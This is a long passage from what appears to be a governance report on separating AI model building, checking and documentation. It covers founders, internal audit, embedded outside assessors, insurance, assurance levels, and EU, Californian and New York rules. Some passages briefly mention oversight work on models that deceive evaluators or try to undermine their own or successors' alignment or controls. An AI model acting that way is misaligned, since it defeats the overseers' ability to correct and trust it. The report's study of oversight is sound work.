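The best-supported claim concerns Microsoft. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, without waiting for the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, but later acknowledged that the tests had used an early version of the model and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand, though it said that approval came afterwards. A company has little reason to admit this falsely, but the admission doesn't show what Altman knew at the time.

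Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes two further episodes in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. By her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found approval for only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who didn't recognise that as his view.

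What is known about these two episodes comes largely from the recollections of people involved in the dispute that led to Altman's dismissal. Either episode could have been a misunderstanding, because a chief executive passes on dozens of messages a week and may misremember some. A law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a short summary, which doesn't settle what Altman said about the approvals.

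Whoever is right, the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them whether another body had approved his company's product. They could have asked the Deployment Safety Board to send them its decisions directly. Asking for proof, as Toner did, takes more effort and starts to sound like an accusation if a director does it often.

### The case for founders as checkers

A founder has several advantages over a hired checker. She controls the budget, can stop a launch, can see any record and is very hard to dismiss. NASA's safety staff had almost none of these advantages before the Columbia accident. Of the six components of independence, a founder mainly lacks a reporting line and a route of appeal that lead to someone other than herself.

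She can also put safety ahead of a deadline without having to persuade anyone above her. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A salaried head of safety with no votes could have recommended this, but would have needed the chief executive to agree.

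The founders' special share made the pause easier, because public shareholders who disliked it couldn't vote the founders out. The share would protect the founders just as well if they launched a model recklessly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the changes, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required)" to hold it back. If that willingness comes from a founder's good judgement, it lasts only as long as the founder stays and doesn't change their mind.

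A technical founder may also understand the system better than any separate checker. If she remembers why the company abandoned a training method three years ago, she may recognise the same fault in a method with a different name. But her knowledge can go out of date. A founder who wrote much of the first model's code and now spends her week with investors and ministers may be confident about a system that other people have since rebuilt.

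A safety manager who misses a fault may move quietly to another company, but a founder's name stays attached to the failure. This should make a founder who manages safety more careful before a launch. After a launch, it can give her the strongest reason to hide a fault, because she has the most to lose from a scandal. In a catastrophe, any personal penalty would be far smaller than the harm.

### Chief executives who chair the board

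Founders often serve as both chief executive and chair of the board, a combination business researchers have studied for decades. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Dalton, Daily and colleagues pooled the results of 31 studies of board leadership, with 69 samples and a combined sample size of 12,915. They found little evidence of a systematic link between combining the posts and a company's financial performance. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Rhoades and colleagues found some advantage in separating the posts, but it depended on the circumstances.

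Studies like these usually report the size of an effect as a correlation between −1 and 1. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in companies' results that it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.05 would account for only 0.25 per cent.

These findings are only loosely relevant to AI safety because they concern profits and share returns, and a decision that is neutral for shareholders can still be terrible for everyone else. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a board may let a successful chief executive become chair as well, or remove a failing one from the chair. The studies do weaken both the founder's argument that splitting the posts would ruin the company and the critic's argument that it reliably improves how companies are run.

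Counting posts can also mislead. A researcher would correctly record that Anthropic has a separate chief executive and chair, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, but that record is little guide to how independent the chair is.

### A five-person start-up

Most founders don't have a trust or a safety committee. Suppose Nora runs a start-up that sells an AI model that answers pharmacists' questions about doses. She wrote most of the code, runs the tests and writes the model card. Omar, the other engineer, works on the app. Two colleagues handle sales and support, and a third designs the interface. Nora owns 60% of the company and releases a new version every three months.

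She can't hire a separate checker, but she can use *compensating controls*, which are safeguards for companies that can't separate the roles. The five below run from cheapest to most expensive, and their costs are invented but plausible.

| Control | Cost per release | Main conflict left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Written pass criteria before testing | 2 hours | Self-review, because Nora chooses the questions and the pass mark |
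| Swapped reviewers | 8 hours, half a day each for Nora and Omar | Power over careers, because Nora sets Omar's pay |
| Decision log | 15 hours, at 15 minutes a day for 60 working days | Equity, because Nora still profits from launching |
| Paid outside reviewer | $8,000 | No superior, because Nora can ignore the findings |
| Recusal on launch day | $10,000 in expected lost sales | Power over careers, if an employee decides in her place |

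Nora writes down that the model must answer at least 95% of 200 dosage questions safely. It answers 186 safely, or 93%. Looking through the 14 failures, she decides that five of the questions were unrealistic, and she may be right. If she drops them, the model's score rises to 186 of 195, or 95.4%, and it passes. But she probably wouldn't have looked for unrealistic questions among the 186 that the model got right. Because she wrote the rule down first, she has to make an explicit exception to launch, and she can't persuade herself later that 93% was always good enough.

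Next, Omar tests the model while Nora tests his app. He should write some of his own questions before he sees hers, so that he is less likely to miss the same things she did. He might ask about doses for children, which she had forgotten. He can also compare the model card with the test results, which takes less than an hour for a short card. But he knows that Nora is counting on this release and that she decides whether he gets a rise, so he may report the failures on children's doses as a "minor gap".

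The decision log records what Nora decided, what evidence she had, who disagreed and what exceptions she made. If she drops five questions in March and six in June, the habit will be visible in the log. She could send a copy to an adviser each month so that nobody can quietly revise it later. The log can't stop a launch, and a founder under pressure may write a persuasive entry to justify one. But Omar can still record his objections there instead of relying on Nora to remember them fairly.

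For $8,000, Nora could hire for a few days a pharmacist who has tested software. The pharmacist doesn't need a rise or a reference from her, and knows things about doses that neither engineer does. Nora would still be choosing and paying the reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat did. She could reduce that problem a little by letting Omar choose the reviewer and paying the whole fee before the work starts. The findings would be harder to ignore if she also agreed in advance to show them to her largest customer.

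Recusal means that Nora leaves the launch decision to someone else. Suppose a customer will cancel a $40,000 contract if the release is late, and the other person delays one release in four. That costs the company an average of $10,000 per release, not counting any harm the delays prevent. If Omar decides, he has to disappoint his employer whenever he delays a release. An outside adviser with no shares would be better placed, as long as she has seen the test results and the log and wasn't chosen for being agreeable. Nora is still taking part in the decision if she keeps asking Omar how it's going.

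Nora can use the first three controls at every release, since they take 25 hours of staff time over three months. She might keep the last two for bigger changes, such as the first version that recommends a dose instead of looking one up. Omar should help decide which changes count as big, because Nora would save $18,000 by calling a change small.

Nora could also abandon any of these controls when they became inconvenient, and nobody in the company could stop her. But if a customer such as a hospital group made the written criteria and the log a condition of its contract, she would need its consent to drop them. Keeping them would also help her make the sale.

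## Internal audit and outside reviewers

A hospital group that makes Nora's test criteria a condition of its contract needs a way to check whether she follows them. The board of a large developer has the same problem with its managers. Directors who aren't executives usually work part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the people they are supposed to oversee. They can get a second account from an internal audit team, which works for the company but reports to the board, or from outside reviewers.

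### What an internal audit team does

Internal audit is the third line in the three lines model. Its staff choose a *control* (a step the company relies on to reduce a risk), gather evidence of whether it works, and report to the board. Managers can respond to the findings and correct factual errors, but they don't edit the conclusions.

In a typical company, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that account, as Schuett (2024) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. If the risk officer reported that Dana's weapons filter blocked 94% of dangerous requests, an auditor would check how the company calculated the figure and might tell the board that the figure hid the filter's results in Hindi.

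### Auditing one claim

Suppose a developer's managers tell the board that they ran all required tests before every launch this year, and Ines, an internal auditor, has to check this. She takes the list of required tests from the safety framework in force on each launch date, because the product team's checklist may have left something out. She also has to decide whether "launch" means the day customers got the model or the day employees began using it, which could be months earlier.

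Next, Ines counts the launches herself, using records from the servers that run the company's models. She finds 12, but the product team had counted 11 because it called one model a minor update.

Ines then checks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. The release software won't launch a model without a completed test form, but the product manager can fill in the form without attaching any results. So she compares the forms with the testing system's logs, which record when each test finished and which version of the model it used. Each of the 12 launches required 15 tests, so she has 180 to check. Of these, 171 ran on the right version in time, six ran on an earlier version that the builders later changed, and three, all for the "minor" update, never ran.

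Checking only a sample would have been quicker but riskier. A random sample of 20 tests would have missed all nine failures about a third of the time, and a sample of 60 about 2% of the time.

Ines also interviews Ravi, who says the builders changed one model in the week before launch and nobody had time to repeat the tests. She couldn't have learned this from the logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample layout for reporting a finding, which Ines might complete like this.

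| Part of the finding | What Ines reports |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Nine of 180 required tests didn't run on the launched model before launch |
| Impact | Managers told the board that testing was complete when it wasn't |
| Recommendation | Connect the release software to the test logs, and block any model that has changed since its tests |
| Management's response | Agreed, except for urgent security fixes |
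| Owner and deadline | Head of release engineering, end of March |

In April, Ines should try to launch a changed model on a test server to see whether the software blocks it. She should also find out how often managers have used the exception for security fixes.

Even a perfect score of 180 wouldn't show that the tests were adequate. A filter tested only in English would pass this audit if the framework required only English tests. In a separate audit, Ines could examine how the company chooses its tests, and Schuett suggests that auditors ask other developers what they test for.

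### The argument for internal audit and its limits

Schuett expects three benefits from internal audit. First, auditors could find safety practices that don't work, including cases where a company follows its safety framework only superficially to avoid an expensive pause. They could attend the meetings where managers judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Second, auditors could give the board information that hasn't passed through the chief executive. Third, an employee could report misconduct to the auditors without going to her managers or revealing secrets outside the company.

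The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where studies have linked it with stronger controls and less fraud. But well-run companies may be more likely to set up good audit teams, so these studies don't show how much an AI developer would gain.

Schuett also describes three limitations. The first is friction, because audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also benefit the company, since Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demo. That example shows that rushing can be expensive, but a share price can recover, and investors might not have reacted to a more dangerous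 but hidden fault.

Senior managers can also capture the audit team informally. Ines may formally report to the board but hope the chief executive will give her a better job in two years. Schuett therefore wants outside reviewers as well. Reporting directly to the board is also less useful if the founders dominate it, because Ines's report may go to the people it criticises.

The third limitation is that the benefits depend on the auditors' skill and willingness to find problems. Few people know both AI and auditing, and internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. An auditor who has spent ten years checking invoices could find the three missing tests, but might not realise that changing a model after a test can invalidate the result.

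Schuett found no public evidence that any leading developer had an internal audit team for these risks. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was giving boards assurance about companies' safety governance as a whole. A developer may have set up a team since then without announcing it. Large listed companies such as Google and Meta almost certainly have internal auditors, and Anthropic will face similar expectations now that the public can buy its shares. But a team that checks the accounts may never examine safety test records. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does related technical work by trying to show how the company's alignment methods could fail, but that is different from telling the board whether managers follow their own rules.

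### Staffing, access and frequency

A developer can hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm, or combine the two. Internal auditors learn how the company really operates and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. Internal auditors also need a waiting period before auditing anything they helped to design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, and sharing secrets with it creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. A young company could begin with an outside firm, as the British bank Monzo did in 2018 before moving most of the work in-house by 2024.

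An illustrative plan allows 100 days to audit tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 for its safety filters and 80 for the company's response to incidents. The three audits total 280 days, more than one person works in a year.

Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor might need into four kinds:

- *Structural* information covers who is supposed to decide what, and includes organisation charts and board minutes.
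- *Procedural* information describes how a control is supposed to work, such as the rules in the release software.
- *Operational* information shows what people do in practice, and comes from interviews and incident records.
- *Technical* information includes test results, system logs and the model itself.

With only the first two kinds, Ines could have reported that the company had a sensible rule about testing before launch, but she needed the logs to find the nine failures and the interview to explain some of them. Technical information is also the most dangerous to leak, particularly a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors limited time with such material in a monitored room. If the company still refuses access, they want auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance.

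Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. Auditing everything every quarter would keep the findings current but take testers away from testing. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for slow-changing matters such as the board's powers, more frequent audits for a few fast-changing risks, and quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks after unexpected events. Software could also run some checks continuously, such as Ines's comparison of forms with logs, but someone would have to audit the software.

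### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers used to see a model mainly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, objects that a model can do harm inside the company long before then. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose earlier in development, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it. It proposes using *embedded assessors*, people employed by an outside body who work inside a developer with access close to that of staff. Apollo Research was preparing to offer this service, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the break-in did involve an unreleased OpenAI model.

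Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside reviewers employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR by 15 October. It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR has six people at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

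METR publishes its own conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

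These terms gave Anthropic less room to redact than the terms for an assessment that METR published three weeks later. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is why so much of METR's evidence is missing. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, but it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. If Anthropic keeps to the narrower categories in later assessments, readers should see more of the evidence, though one of those categories, details of how its models are built, could still cover a lot.

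### OpenAI's four outside assessors

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. Each organization has an agreed scope, and OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, waiting periods, disputes and conversations with employees. The protocol on conversations matters after Korbak's dismissal because employees need to know what they may tell an assessor.

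Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower arrangements than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |
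| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of earlier runs |
| What the public will learn | METR's conclusions, minus redactions in narrow categories | Public reports, including the limits on the work | Results for released models only, minus redacted non-public information |

Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, though a company could use them to keep out an unwelcome critic. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which discourages unreasonable refusals.

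Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results for such models, which is where Apollo Research thinks outside scrutiny matters most. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee. The directors may therefore know about a danger that the public doesn't, but this helps only if they act on it.

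The assessors also differ in whether AI companies pay them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR has in the past turned down payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepted free use of their models. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture, and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure, but an assessor can still fear losing the access its research and reputation depend on.

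OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's offer to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that it hasn't met Altman's commitment.

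The new terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. A company with that power can block an entire report, while one with a right of redaction has to leave visible gaps. Transluce and OpenAI have also agreed on a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

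### Developers who choose their own referees

Anthropic and OpenAI chose these assessors and can probably end the arrangements, since no law requires either company to keep them. A fixed term makes this easier, because OpenAI could choose not to invite Transluce back after six weeks instead of having to dismiss it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, depends on Anthropic's permission, and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

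Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, which address part of the criticism. METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion without Anthropic's consent, and it has since criticised the company's August risk report. But six people still can't follow everything at a large developer, and Anthropic can send its reviewers away, which a bank can't do with its examiners. Social ties between reviewers and Anthropic's staff may be hard to avoid while so few people know how to test these models, but METR could keep anyone with a close friend at Anthropic off the team.

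Anthropic has given up some control over outside reviews of its risk reports. Before April 2026, managers could skip a review whenever the policy didn't require one. Since then, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and reject a reviewer who seems too friendly.

Approving a reviewer gives the Trust less power than choosing one. If ten organisations could do the work and the Trust would accept six of them, managers can propose the most lenient of the six. The trustees could reduce this advantage by asking for a shortlist, or by picking at random from the acceptable organisations, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants. The Trust's approval power covers reviews of risk reports, so it doesn't obviously extend to METR's embedded team, whose access comes from a separate promise.

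### Making insurers check

Some lawmakers want the government to license private organisations that would certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay their certifier, which would have a financial reason to be lenient. The essay proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. A developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage.

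An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to look for faults that a reviewer on a flat salary lacks. If it charges careful companies less, the developer also has a reason to fix them. But the insurer's incentive is limited to the loss it covers. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and an $8 million inspection would lead to fixes that cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million but the insurer's expected payout by only $5 million, so the insurer would skip it.

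Insurers also have trouble finding out what their customers do. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see whether the safeguards a customer describes exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' safeguards. Customers resist sharing internal data because the insurer might use it against them in a dispute, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. An insurer may also prefer not to check, because if it finds a weakness and does nothing, somebody could sue it.

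These accounts mostly concern businesses that use AI. An insurer covering one of a handful of developers could demand much more information in return for a large policy, but it might not want to sell one. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If the law required insurance that nobody sold, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to provide the cover. An insurer would also need competent inspectors and might well hire the same few organisations that developers use now, though these would at least be working for a client that loses money if they miss something.

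### Levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" can describe three weeks of testing or several years of access to everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
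| AAL-1 | A few weeks with one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Careless work and selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample, and sustained concealment |
| AAL-3 | Years, with authority to examine anything of concern | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
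| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware, and surprise inspections | Deliberate attempts to deceive the auditor | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The claim Ines examined was that all required tests ran before launch. An outside auditor would need AAL-2 to confirm it. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly have to accept the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that AAL-2 could be practical by mid-2026, but that the two higher levels weren't yet feasible.

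By these descriptions, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, though its open-ended length resembles AAL-3. To reach AAL-3, METR would need authority to examine anything of concern, and Anthropic could still withdraw its access.

The estimated costs, all very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. Any of these would be a minor expense for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Nora's start-up, which had to think carefully about spending $8,000 on a reviewer, couldn't afford even AAL-1.

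A level describes how deeply an auditor looked, and a developer could still seek out a lenient auditor at any level. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. These organizations would also have to follow the stricter independence rules and could lose clients as a result.

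## What laws and standards require

AI developers chose most of the arrangements described so far and can reverse them. A law could prevent that, but few current laws require different people to build a model, check it and document it. Some laws only require a company to name who is responsible, and others only to disclose how it governs itself.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of their "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes closer than the other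 instruments here to requiring separate roles. The chapter's chairs assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Oversight belongs to the board, and the other three roughly match the three lines model.

| Responsibility | Large company | Small or mid-sized company |
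|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company handles risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | One board member can take the main responsibility |
| Ownership, meaning managing the risk | Executives who also run research or products, and managers under them | The same |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, who must not also be responsible for research or products | At least one executive, with no ban on other duties |
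| Assurance that the process is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate | The board reviews the process periodically |

The code therefore leaves the builders' bosses in charge of managing risk, but makes an executive who doesn't run research or products responsible for assessing it. This rule applies to executives, so Ravi could still work in Dana's team as long as a separate executive was responsible for the risk assessments.

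The table also describes a safe harbour, under which a company that follows all of it, as appropriate for its models' risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. A company that does something else has to show that its allocation is clear and suits its structure. OpenAI could lose the presumption if it gave the monitoring role to Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety, but it could give the role to another executive. Anthropic would have had the same problem if the code had existed in 2024 and the company had relied on a Responsible Scaling Officer who was also chief science officer.

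The code requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. The amounts must be appropriate to the risk, but the code sets no minimum.

The conditions on independence are looser. A company must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code's examples include giving risk staff enough independence to assess models without bias. Other examples are anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These are only examples, so a company could lack one and still comply. The code also gives no checker the authority to stop a launch. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it decides that it is.

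Signatories to the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They can redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable, give the conditions under which that view would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. The code doesn't specify who writes the report.

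The report must also include all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. In Ravi's test of the weapons filter, 100 of the 500 requests were in Hindi, and 30 of the 500 got through. Five random samples would have about a two-in-three chance of including a Hindi request, but only about a one-in-four chance of including a request that got through. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it can check an author's summary against the raw results.

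### Quality management and documentation under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system, including test procedures and an "accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. The provider must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years.

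Under the EU AI Act, the provider of many high-risk systems can check its own compliance and then sign a declaration that includes the signatory's name and job. The Act doesn't prohibit the person who built the system from signing the declaration, though the provider remains liable if the system doesn't comply.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Providers relying on the delay can confirm the dates in the amended text.

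Developers of general-purpose models have different documentation duties, including keeping technical documentation for regulators and giving information to companies that build on the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The rules require documents but do not require separate authors or reviewers for them.

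### California's SB 53

California's main law on advanced AI is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called *SB 53*. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. These companies must write, implement and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe their internal governance practices, how they review risk assessments before deciding whether to launch a model, and how they use outside assessors.

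The law lets each company decide what those practices are. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore lawfully publish a framework in which the head of research approves her own models.

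A developer that published a framework promising a separate reviewer and then didn't use one would face greater legal risk than one that never made the promise, because SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks and bans materially misleading statements about whether they do. This may encourage vague promises, since "We review risks appropriately" is harder to break than "an executive outside research reviews every launch".

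The EU code may counteract this. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could cover both the EU and Californian regimes in one document, with sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. If a company published the code's division of roles in its Californian framework, that voluntary arrangement could become binding in California.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's specific protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ravi would qualify, but Dana might not, even though she is more likely to know that somebody put medical texts back into the training data. She might have to rely on California's general whistleblower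 law. Merging the building and checking teams could therefore make it less clear which employees SB 53 protects.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Officers and directors receive regular updates on these reports, but one who is accused of wrongdoing doesn't have to be sent updates about that accusation. This exception helps an employee who complains about a founder, though the other directors, who still get the updates, may be the founder's friends.

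Retaliation carries a penalty of $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes. The employee can also sue, which may worry the company more than the penalty. The institute adds that no agency has clear power to act when someone reports a danger that doesn't break the law.

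### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version, which the State Senate has since replaced, required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law now mainly requires disclosure, including published safety plans.

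Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments define a large developer by revenue instead of computing power, which narrows the group with the heaviest duties. The final law does not require third-party audits or include its own whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law does require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

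New York may still end up with more detailed rules than California, because the law gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it could draw on its experience with risk officers and internal auditors, but the law doesn't require it to mandate separate roles.

### NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, but it addresses self-review more directly than the state laws do. It recommends that regular assessments involve internal experts who weren't "front-line developers" of the system, independent assessors, or both. It also describes a best practice of separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it.

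A company could meet this NIST recommendation by using a colleague from another team, because NIST doesn't require a separate manager or budget. That makes the recommendation affordable for a small company, but the head of product could still set the colleague's pay.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for the system an organisation uses to manage AI. Companies can adopt it voluntarily and pay an outside body to certify them. Senior managers must assign responsibility for meeting the standard and for reporting on how well the management system works, but they may give both jobs to one person.

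ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about internal audits. The company must choose auditors and run audits so that both are objective and impartial, and a manager who audited her own work would have trouble meeting that requirement. But an auditor under the standard examines whether the company's management system works, and doesn't necessarily repeat a test of the model. The company also chooses and pays its certifier, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

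### A founder who builds, approves and signs

Suppose Vera founded an AI developer that now has annual revenue of $2 billion and trains some of the most capable models. She leads the training, is responsible for the risk assessments, approves each launch and signs the risk report. Her company has signed the EU code, and its published framework describes her roles accurately.

| Instrument | What it mainly demands | Is Vera's company in breach? |
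|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Different people, at executive level | Not automatically, but it loses the presumption that its allocation is adequate |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Named responsibility | No, if the company documents her responsibilities |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation | No, if the documents are complete |
| SB 53 | Disclosure | No, unless it had promised a separate review |
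| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure | Probably not, for the same reason |
| NIST framework | Different people, as advice | No, though it ignores the advice if only builders assess the models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Named responsibility and impartial audits | No, unless she also audits her own work |

Vera could regain the EU presumption by making another executive responsible for the risk assessments, provided that the board and audit arrangements also fit the code. She could keep leading the training, approving launches and signing the report. The code is the strictest text here, but it doesn't specify who sets the new executive's pay or who can dismiss her. Vera, as founder, could keep both powers, which would leave the executive dependent on her.

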